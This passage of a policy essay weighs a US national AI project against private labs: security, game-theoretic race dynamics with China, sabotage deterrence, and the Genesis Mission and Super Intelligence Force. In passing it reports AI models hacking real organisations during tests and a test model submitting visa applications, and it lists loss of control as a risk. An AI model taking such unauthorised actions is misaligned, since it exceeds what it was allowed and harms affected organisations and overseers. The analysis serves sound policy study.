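Supporters' best argument for a state project is that the government would keep secrets better than companies do, even if it would not keep them well. A company cannot intercept a foreign spy agency's messages to learn whom it is targeting, or investigate an applicant's contacts abroad with a state's resources. It cannot arrest anyone or threaten a foreign government with retaliation. It also has to put its models online to make money, whereas a state project could keep its best model off the internet. Private labs have only a few years of serious security experience, while the foreign agencies they are trying to stop have been spying for decades.

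AI itself strengthens the argument. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach the top security level, raises the concern that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. Cathedral's agents indicate how this might happen. If a small group can soon do what once took a hundred specialists, a lab's current protection will stop fewer attackers each year.

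Agencies could give much of this help to a privately owned lab through one of the milder partnerships. A company would find it harder to give up its customers, and being able to do without them is probably the clearest security advantage of a state project.

Merging the labs would put everything worth stealing in one place. When Anthropic announced Mythos, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* observed that the incentives to steal the company's weights had risen sharply. Spies would put even more effort into stealing from a national project with all the country's best researchers and chips.

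Whether that makes theft more harmful depends on what the thief wants. Suppose there are five labs at the frontier, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of a major theft in a given year. The chance that at least one lab loses its best model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If a single project had a 30 percent chance of a theft, the country would be much safer by this measure. For methods, the five labs would lose an average of one lab's worth of secrets a year. The project would hold all five labs' secrets, so it would lose an average of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 labs' worth. That overstates the project's loss, because the labs already know many of the same things. But centralising still seems more promising for protecting weights, where one stolen model may be enough, than for protecting methods.

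### The costs to research and safety

Tight security slows research in ways a lab's managers may not notice. A researcher who cannot look at another team's failed experiments may repeat them. When a training run goes wrong, the cause may be in the data, the code or the chips, and people who each know only one of these take longer to find it.

The growing use of AI agents increases the drawbacks of compartmentalisation. An agent is most useful when it can read all of a lab's code and records of earlier experiments, which compartments would prevent. If the project gave its agents full access, an employee might learn another team's secrets by asking an agent about them. If it restricted each agent to one compartment, it would lose some of the speed that was supposed to make up for its smaller staff.

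Secrecy can also hide safety problems. Chowdhary cites Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that its Claude models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during the company's own tests. Other labs could learn from that disclosure, but an employee of a classified project who revealed something similar without permission could go to prison. Even at private labs, outside evaluators such as METR see only part of the evidence.

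Nuclear weapons are a bad precedent for a secret AI project. In 1961 a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In a 1969 document, a government engineer concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The public did not see the document until 2013. Officials who knew about the danger could work on safer designs, but voters and outside scientists could not press them to hurry.

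A secret project could still have internal critics. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's bomb designs, and congressional staff with security clearances could inspect an AI project. They would see more of the evidence than outsiders do now, but there would be few of them, and a merged project would have no separate laboratory to review its work unless the government kept one. Security would also suffer, because outsiders like Cathedral could no longer look for weaknesses and report them.

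### How long a secret has to last

If a rival copies the project's methods after a certain delay, a rough way to compare secrecy with its cost is

lead = speed of research × delay before the rival has the methods

Suppose a fairly open project would lose its methods to rivals after three months, giving it a lead of three months of progress. If secrecy slowed research by a fifth, the project would have to keep its methods secret for 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 months to get the same lead, so even a modest improvement in security would be worth the slowdown. If secrecy halved the speed of research, it would have to keep them secret for six months.

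This overstates the case for secrecy, because a good rival also does its own research. If the rival could move at 90 percent of the open project's speed without stealing anything, and secrecy slowed the project to 80 percent, the rival would erase a six-month lead in five years. If secrecy slowed the project to half speed, the rival would erase that lead in 15 months.

AI models currently lose their advantage quickly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released its successor in June, and by July Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked alongside the leading American models. A thief who stole Mythos Preview in April might have held an unusually strong model for only about three months, though perhaps longer in hacking, where it was strongest. The thief would also have had a good starting point for training a better model, and one who kept their access to the lab could steal the next model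 too.

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. In May, hackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals and companies in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

Short-lived secrecy can be worthwhile if people use the time for a specific task. Mozilla used a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to Fortune. For that purpose, Anthropic needed to keep the model away from attackers only until Mozilla had fixed the flaws and users had installed the update. A project seeking a lasting military advantage would have to protect each new model and method for years, against a rival with strong reasons to keep trying to steal them.

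## The Manhattan Trap and Superintelligence Strategy papers: how China might respond

A US project that kept all its secrets could still fail if China decided to stop it, and two papers argue that China would have good reason to try. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that a US race to superintelligence would be self-defeating and that both countries would do better to hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, expects the two countries to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. China's public reaction to American plans has so far been calmer than either paper might suggest, though the United States has not yet started the kind of project they describe.

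### Why a project might be a trap

Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford ask what else would be true if the usual case for racing to build superintelligence were sound. They take no position on how likely superintelligence is.

The argument that the United States urgently needs to build superintelligence before its rivals depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it. It would have to arrive in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, for example by finding and destroying an enemy's missile submarines. The second assumption is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

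But Chinese leaders who believed the same things would see an American project as a threat to China's survival. They would have to act before it succeeded, because afterwards they would be too weak. Katzke and Futerman think China might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that the United States would not start a nuclear war over it. China might also try to steal the project's work. If its spies can get in, China keeps pace and the project gains no lead, but keeping them out gives China more reason to attack. Strict security also gathers the work in one place, where a single attack could destroy it.

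Katzke and Futerman see three conditions under which a state could escape this dilemma, and doubt all of them. Chinese leaders might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then China would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race. The United States might hide how close it was to success, but that would be very hard for a project that used so much electricity and so many chips. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning that an attack was not worth the risk. That would require a close race, which would leave no spare time for safety work, and supporters want a lead partly to have time for that work.

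A sealed project is the worse half of the dilemma because it risks war, while a leaky one mostly wastes money. The leaky project also comes close to meeting the third condition, because if China could copy most of the work, it would have reason to think it might win.

### The game and the value of winning

People often describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so both race and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with the following payoffs:

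| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

The paper prints these numbers with the column player's payoff first. A reader who assumes the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, will find that holding back is always the better choice, so there would be no dilemma.

Suppose the United States thinks there is a probability *p* that China will hold back. Its expected payoffs are

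holding back: 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 10*p*

racing: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better if 10*p* is more than 1 + *p*, that is, if *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. On these numbers, a government that thought there was only a one-in-eight chance of China holding back should still hold back itself.

That result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman make it low because they think the winner would still be in great danger. China might attack before the project finished. If the project succeeded, it would have built a system that could overpower any army, and the sudden leap that made this possible would have left little time to learn how to control it. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as the United States had over China, and could use it to stage a coup.

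Someone who thinks these dangers are small would choose a higher number. If winning alone is worth *W*, holding back is better only when

10*p* > *Wp* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 ÷ (11 − *W*) for *W* below 11

If *W* is 5, the United States will hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 17 percent chance that China will too. If *W* is 9, the chance must be more than 50 percent. Once *W* passes 10, the United States would race even if it were certain that China would hold back, because it would rather win alone than share restraint. If both governments have this preference, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if only one does, restraint fails, because its rival will expect it to race and will race too.

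Much of Aschenbrenner's disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be to the country that owned it. Game theory can show that the answer depends on *W*, but it can't determine *W*, because the payoffs are only illustrations and nobody can measure the real ones.

Good monitoring would make each side more confident that the other was holding back, and it would reduce the harm if one side cheated. Suppose the United States noticed a secret Chinese project early enough to recover half of what it would otherwise lose by starting late. Its payoff for holding back while China raced would rise from 0 to 0.5, and the minimum chance of China holding back that would justify the United States doing the same would fall from 1/9 to 1/17.

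Arms control often fails because inspectors who check one weapon may learn about others. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to monitor, because the largest training sites stand out and a state could keep its military computers elsewhere. This seems less convincing in 2026, because companies train their commercial models in the largest data centres. An inspector would have to work out whether the next training run was for a product, a weapon or both. Katzke and Futerman also warn that monitoring would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed fewer chips.

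### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to stop a bid for AI dominance by damaging it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, each country avoids starting a project that threatens to give it control over its rivals, because it knows they would sabotage the project.

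*Superintelligence Strategy* expects China's response to escalate in steps, beginning with espionage. If the spies reported dangerous progress, saboteurs might secretly spoil training runs. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling could follow, and finally missile strikes. A compound in the desert would be especially exposed because it would be easy to see and hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that such sites are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and that protecting them would take time and effort away from the race.

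*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the MAIM authors, asks Americans to imagine that Beijing had taken the lead and was close to building AI that could improve itself. Washington would probably at least try to interfere, so we should expect China to consider doing the same if the United States were in the lead.

MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation, and its critics complain that Superintelligence Strategy blurs the two. The paper predicts that states will threaten to sabotage dangerous projects, and it recommends that they make such threats safer by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, allowing some inspection and leaving their own data centres vulnerable. Someone planning a national project needs to worry mainly about the prediction, because it could come true even if nobody followed the recommendation.

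### Other ways a project could fail

China's response is only one of the obstacles a US project would have to get past. Barnett and Scher list seven ways it could fail, in roughly the order they might happen:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or rogue states get hold of dangerous AI.
3. The project leads to war or sabotage.
4. Progress stalls because the project runs out of computing power or ideas.
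5. People lose control of the AI.
6. The AI works but does not produce a decisive advantage, perhaps because nuclear deterrence survives.
7. Someone uses the AI to seize power at home, or leaders decide that they cannot use it acceptably.

Any one of the seven failures would stop the project from reaching its goals. If the project had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each one, and the risks were independent, it would have about a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of avoiding them all. The risks are not independent, since a large lead over China would leave more time to prevent a loss of control. But a larger lead would also give China more reason to attack, so reducing one risk could increase another.

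Barnett and Scher also note that countries other than China might respond. In one of their examples, Russia threatens nuclear war if the United States attempts an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Russia might have more reason than China to use force, because it has a large nuclear arsenal and little chance of catching up in AI.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, group the dangers for the United States into three: losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of what it built. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that China would attack, because many officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed country over something that looks harmless would be extraordinary. They think the risk of an attack would rise sharply if a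 rival's AI were obviously improving itself.

A war could also start without a deliberate decision to stop the project. Rendall and colleagues point out that officials cannot count AI the way they count missiles, and that tests of what AI can do are often wrong. Two governments could therefore both believe they would win. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan, and might tempt a country falling behind to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons.

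### Whether China would race anyway

Supporters of a national project can reply that China will try to build superintelligence whatever the United States does. In the game, *p* is then zero and racing is the better choice, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. This is a reasonable argument for staying in the race, but it does not show that the government should run the American effort, because the country is already competing through its private labs.

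There is little public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were, and that neither China nor the US has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race has been built and promoted almost entirely by people and companies with US ties. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, writes that Chinese officials care most about spreading AI through the economy in ways the state can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of limits on their industry and partly because of government policy.

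Chinese companies are more ambitious. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that their leaders now speak openly about self-improving AI. Zhipu, a leading lab, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement a very plain idea. The writer's impression is that these companies take AGI seriously but do not yet think much about superintelligence. They could build it without meaning to, since a company that automates its research for commercial reasons may not know where to stop.

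The absence of public evidence does not rule out a secret Chinese state project. But if China is not yet racing, a US project could start the race that its supporters use to justify it. Japan's Fifth Generation plan similarly led other governments to compete, though they had far less to fear.

### Whether private labs would provoke China just as much

Another reply is that China has as much to fear from OpenAI or Anthropic as from a government project. The logic of MAIM partly supports this. Hendrycks and Khoja say the trigger for sabotage should be a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. Any lab, public or private, could run such a fleet. American companies are already moving in that direction, as OpenAI's research agents show.

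Company leaders have also said things that would worry Beijing. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". A Chinese analyst who read it might not care much that Anthropic is a private company.

Still, a government project would probably be more alarming. Barnett and Scher judge its risk of war to be high and that of lightly regulated private development to be medium. A company has an obvious commercial reason to build better AI, which gives Chinese leaders a less frightening explanation for its work. It also sells most of its models, so foreign experts can test them and see roughly how good they are. A closed state project would remove both the explanation and the tests. Partnerships between government and companies fall in between, though China might see little difference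 between a state project and a company that did most of its work for the Pentagon.

### Whether sabotage would work

The published critics of MAIM mostly doubt that sabotage would be reliable or worth the risk. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies could provide good enough information to justify starting a war. Merging the US labs into a national project at one site would greatly weaken the objection about targets and make an unlikely attack more practical.

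Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China would struggle to say which improvement in AI went too far, because AI improves a little at a time, whereas a nuclear missile launch is unmistakable. A cyberattack might only delay the project, because engineers can repair a data centre or move the training elsewhere. Sabotage could also lead to a much bigger war. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

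Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM requires countries to observe each other's progress, which is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* admits. China could miss a dangerous project or attack one that was not making progress.

The threat of sabotage may also be a weak deterrent. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a country that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If the United States thought there was an 80 percent chance that China would destroy the US project, carrying on would still give it a 20 percent chance of success, compared with none if it stopped. The threat would work only if an attack would harm the United States much more than losing the project, and such attacks are also the most likely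 to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on defences, which would slow it down, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. They add that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so critics should not judge it by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They also argue that threats need not be precise, because the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

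The two sides also disagree about how much time China would have to act. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI could improve itself to a dangerous level within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest this would take months or years. If Abecassis is right, China would have to attack before the fastest progress began, when it would be least sure that an attack was necessary.

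Neither side cites a known case of one country sabotaging another's AI training. The closest evidence, from attacks on nuclear programmes, gives the critics some support. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of those countries had nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration considered action against China's nuclear programme in 1963 and sounded out Moscow, but no attack followed, and China tested its first bomb the next year. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969 but did not, even though China had only a small arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran, but attacking the United States would be far more dangerous.

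Missile strikes therefore seem unlikely unless Chinese leaders were convinced they were about to lose everything. Espionage and secret sabotage are much more plausible, because they cost less and China could deny them. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing model weights as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. A national project would probably face constant attempts at both espionage and sabotage.

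Some of the critics' arguments also count against the project. If China could not tell how close the United States was to superintelligence, it might attack too early, even if no one had adopted MAIM as a policy. Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information would make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal.

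### Whether a clear lead would deter China

Supporters might hope to get so far ahead that China would give up. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might try this by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage, protecting its data centres against attack and hiding its progress so that China would not know where or when to strike. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than a MAIM standoff without clear rules. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a heavily protected, secretive race would cause panic.

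A lead could deter an attack once the United States had superintelligence. The dangerous period would come before that, when China could see the lead growing and still had time to respond. The early nuclear age is only partly reassuring. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States while only the Americans had the bomb, but it kept working on its own. The American lead was also less frightening than the one these papers describe, because the United States had few bombs at first and could not have disarmed the Soviet Union.

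A lead in AI might not be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind in early 2025, and judging by Kimi K3, the gap still seems small. Small gaps might matter much more if AI took over research. If research ran at ten times its usual speed, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of ordinary progress. Mazarr doubts such a sudden change will happen. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so there would be no single moment when one country could take control.

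Nuclear weapons might also keep their value. Rendall and colleagues say that James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks countermeasures could protect these weapons even against superintelligence. If Fearon or Mazarr is right, China would have much less reason to attack. But the United States would also have much less to gain from the project, since the main argument for racing is that the winner would dominate everyone else. Supporters cannot easily ask for money on the grounds that superintelligence would be decisive, then assume it would not be when they discuss China's reaction.

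### What Beijing has said about American state plans

China's reactions to government plans in 2026 ranged from angry to polite. In March a journalist asked about reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about tools that would search China's power grid for weaknesses. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), the spokesperson Mao Ning called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. The journalist also quoted someone familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who said the plan was a response to China's own actions. In a security dilemma like this one, each side usually describes its preparations as a response to the other's.

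The tone was very different that autumn. President Trump had begun to call AI "super intelligence", and American officials used the term when describing the results of a September summit with Xi Jinping. China's foreign ministry said that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force a week later, Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) covered it in one neutral sentence. China Daily's *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026) quoted experts who wanted the United States to be more open and to work with China on AI safety.

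ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises a dismissive article by the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argued that a new name would not fix AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry. Analysts who think AI is overrated are unlikely to recommend going to war to stop it.

These polite responses are weak evidence about how China would treat a real project. The Force has no statutory authority, a new name for AI poses no threat, and both governments wanted their summit to go well. The only angry response was to a plan that directly targeted Chinese infrastructure. This suggests that a project's stated purpose may matter more to Beijing than the government's role in it, though one case is not enough to be sure.

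### Chip controls and American companies

Beijing has used harsher language about measures that hurt its own companies. At AI talks between the two governments before Trump's return to office, Chinese officials objected strongly to American chip restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The 2024 proposals for a national project came later, so they cannot have caused these complaints.

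Much of the anger in 2026 was about distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers. A commentary from Fudan University quotes a White House memorandum that accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. In April China's foreign ministry dismissed American claims about the labs' intellectual property as "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that after American officials raised the possibility of sanctions, China's commerce ministry called their threats a typical form of "AI hegemony".

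A critic of a national project could easily misuse these statements. They show that China resents American efforts to hold back its industry, but it would probably do so with or without a state project. They also show that avoiding such a project would not by itself end the rivalry.

### What China has done

China has discussed AI risks with other countries more than a state trying to win a secret race would need to. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites a Global AI Governance Action Plan from July 2025 and a Chinese counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. In September 2026, Beijing and Washington agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that they would "do some joint guardrails", and the US treasury secretary said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs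 reports that China's own account of the meeting was short and added little.

Joining talks commits a government to little, so it can take part while preparing for a race. Any Chinese plans to spy on or sabotage American projects would be secret. Even if public evidence shows that China is willing to talk, it therefore can't establish that China would leave a US project alone.

A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that AI in an intelligence explosion could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on this risk in such an authoritative publication. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

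If Chinese leaders share that fear, they probably put a low value on winning alone, which Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma requires. They would still have to judge what the American government thinks. Trump has talked about joint guardrails, but he has also declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who took that literally would conclude that the United States values winning at well above 10 and would race whatever China did.

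## The Genesis Mission and other designs meant to avoid these costs

The US government already runs a large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which officials compare to the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it under the Department of Energy in November 2025, and so far it has caused few of the problems that critics expect from a national AI project. Researchers have competed to join it, foreign nationals can take part, and China has little reason to fear it. This suggests that the objections apply mainly to closed projects. But Genesis is not trying to build superintelligence, so it can't show that a government could do that without driving people away or alarming rivals. Several writers have proposed designs for more ambitious projects that would still avoid some of the harm.

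### What the Genesis Mission does

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that created the programme, directs the energy secretary to build a shared computing platform for science. The platform will combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and data federal agencies have collected over decades. Researchers will use it to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order lists fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and computer chips.

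The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). That would take growth of about 7 percent a year (1.072¹⁰ ≈ 2). Economists have no agreed way to measure scientific productivity, so it may be hard to tell whether the programme has succeeded.

Private companies supply many of the AI models. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, all of which stayed independent. Such partnerships can change. Wilkinson reported for the news site FedScoop that the department did not directly answer questions about Anthropic's changing role in the programme.

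The Genesis Mission is a $5 billion programme, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026). Even if the department spent it all in one year, that would be at most about a twentieth of the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost as a share of the economy. The grants so far are smaller. The department announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, mostly at national laboratories, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). It then opened a competition for another $294 million.

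That competition drew more applications than any other in the department's history. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 winners, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. Most of the projects are small. A typical team gets between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months to show that AI can improve one piece of research. In October the department added 12 larger projects worth $159 million, or about $13 million each. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two of them. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of its experimental fusion device, and a team in San Diego will make a database of RNA structures five times larger. "Super Intelligence" in the title is Trump's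 new name for AI, and does not mean that the money is for building superintelligence.

It is too early to judge the results. Small projects have a review after six months, and the department chose the first of them in July 2026, so none can reach that point before January 2027. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, says the larger teams have already shown what is possible, but the project descriptions mostly cover what the teams will build. The order required a first annual report to the president by 24 November 2026 but did not require anyone to publish it.

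The number of applicants is good evidence that researchers will work with the government on AI if they can keep their jobs and stay where they are, but weaker evidence of how many would join a frontier project. Most of the applicants are scientists who use AI, and they depend on federal grants in a way that engineers at OpenAI do not. Some may have applied because other funding was scarce. Zhang reports that Gil rejected claims that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis.

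### Who may take part

The Genesis Mission's rules on who can take part are much looser than security clearance rules. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), team leaders and members do not have to be US citizens or permanent residents, as long as they can legally do the work where they will do it. Foreign institutions may join a team but not lead one. If a team wants to pay a foreign partner, the department advises it to show that no American partner could offer the same skills.

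The executive order is stricter in tone, requiring "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for the platform's users and compliance with classification and export rules. It also directs officials to look for opportunities to work with other countries. Officials can do both if they match the checks to the sensitivity of the work, as Just Security proposes for private labs.

Some senators want to exclude people by nationality instead. In January 2026, 11 Republicans urged the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to ban Chinese nationals from the national laboratories. *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, published by Senator Tom Cotton's office, names Genesis as a particular concern. The senators wrote that the department had approved 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in fiscal year 2024, according to MeriTalk. Senators Cotton and Lee wrote again in June to ask whether the department would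 cap Chinese participation even in unclassified research.

IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports, from the June letter, that Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits to the laboratories, had 1,300 long research assignments and held 2,100 jobs there in fiscal year 2025. These figures don't show how many had access to anything sensitive, or how many work on Genesis, which began almost two months after that fiscal year ended. But they do show how many people a ban could affect. Cotton and Lee introduced a bill in 2025 to restrict access by nationals of adversary countries, and the Washington Free Beacon reported a further push in Congress in 2026. If a ban passed, Genesis could lose foreign researchers even if none of its work became secret.

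### Manhattan Project language

The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". ExecutiveGov reports that Wright invoked both that project and the Apollo programme at the launch. Genesis has little in common with the Manhattan Project except its parent department, which inherited the wartime laboratories. Its 342 participating institutions have no central site and are not working towards a single product. Los Alamos and Sandia, both weapons laboratories, together lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

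Genesis also lacks the computing power for a race to superintelligence. The biggest machine announced for it in 2025, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, was to have 100,000 advanced chips, while a frontier training site has several times as many. But the order allows large-scale model training on the platform, so a later government could expand it.

The language used to describe Genesis can do harm even if the programme stays open. The senators argued that Genesis existed to beat China in AI and that Chinese nationals should therefore be kept away from it. Their case would have been weaker if Wright had presented it as a way to design better fusion reactors. Foreign governments may also respond to the language, as Japan's rivals did in the 1980s. A Chinese official who wanted a bigger budget could quote the order's claim that America is in a race for "global technology dominance", even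 though the grants themselves give China little to fear.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force sounds more like a national AI project than Genesis does, but it is a task force and does not build AI. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
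- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Their job is to coordinate federal policy on AI and consult companies, consumers and religious groups, among others. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), they have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

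The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started the 120 days, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The period therefore ends on 12 February 2027. At the meeting, the leaders commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, but did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to set up a system for labs to warn the government about break-ins, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

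None of this requires a researcher to get a clearance or change employer. It gives the government more information about the labs but little new power over them. Clayton is also overseeing a voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump calls "morally binding". A lab that broke the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from officials with powers of their own.

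### An Apollo programme for AI

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes a much bigger programme than Genesis, led by civilians and open to public view. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost the equivalent of $100 billion a year today. Their programme would pay for safety research, technical approaches that companies neglect, new power stations, and local offices to help small businesses adopt AI.

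They reason that AGI will be useful in thousands of ways, like electricity, and will not be a single "wonder weapon". If so, the country that spreads it through its economy will gain more than the one that invents it first. Spreading it requires public trust, and they think a secret military project would destroy that trust. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public support partly because people associated it with bombs. (Reactors also became very expensive, which bombs do not explain.)

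Apollo gives them some support. NASA hired about 30 engineers from the Canadian aircraft maker Avro after Canada cancelled its Arrow fighter in 1959, and some became senior figures in the Moon programme. Apollo's openness did not prevent a rival response: the Soviet Union approved its own crewed Moon landing in 1964 and kept the effort secret for decades. But it tried to build a better rocket rather than attack the American ones. An open AI programme might likewise lead China to spend more without making it consider sabotage.

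Chessen and Martell also warn that a race to build data centres and power stations could favour China, which they say is adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. This is also a problem for their own programme, which would need the same electricity.

Chessen and Martell think trying to lock up knowledge about AGI would fail, but they describe the most expensive models as national assets that need protection from theft. The programme would probably share many of its methods and guard its model weights. A small core of staff would still face strict vetting. This seems a sensible compromise if Chessen and Martell are right that AGI will not be decisive. Aschenbrenner expects it to be decisive, and in his view they would be giving away the methods that matter most.

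### Several labs, allied labs or protected labs

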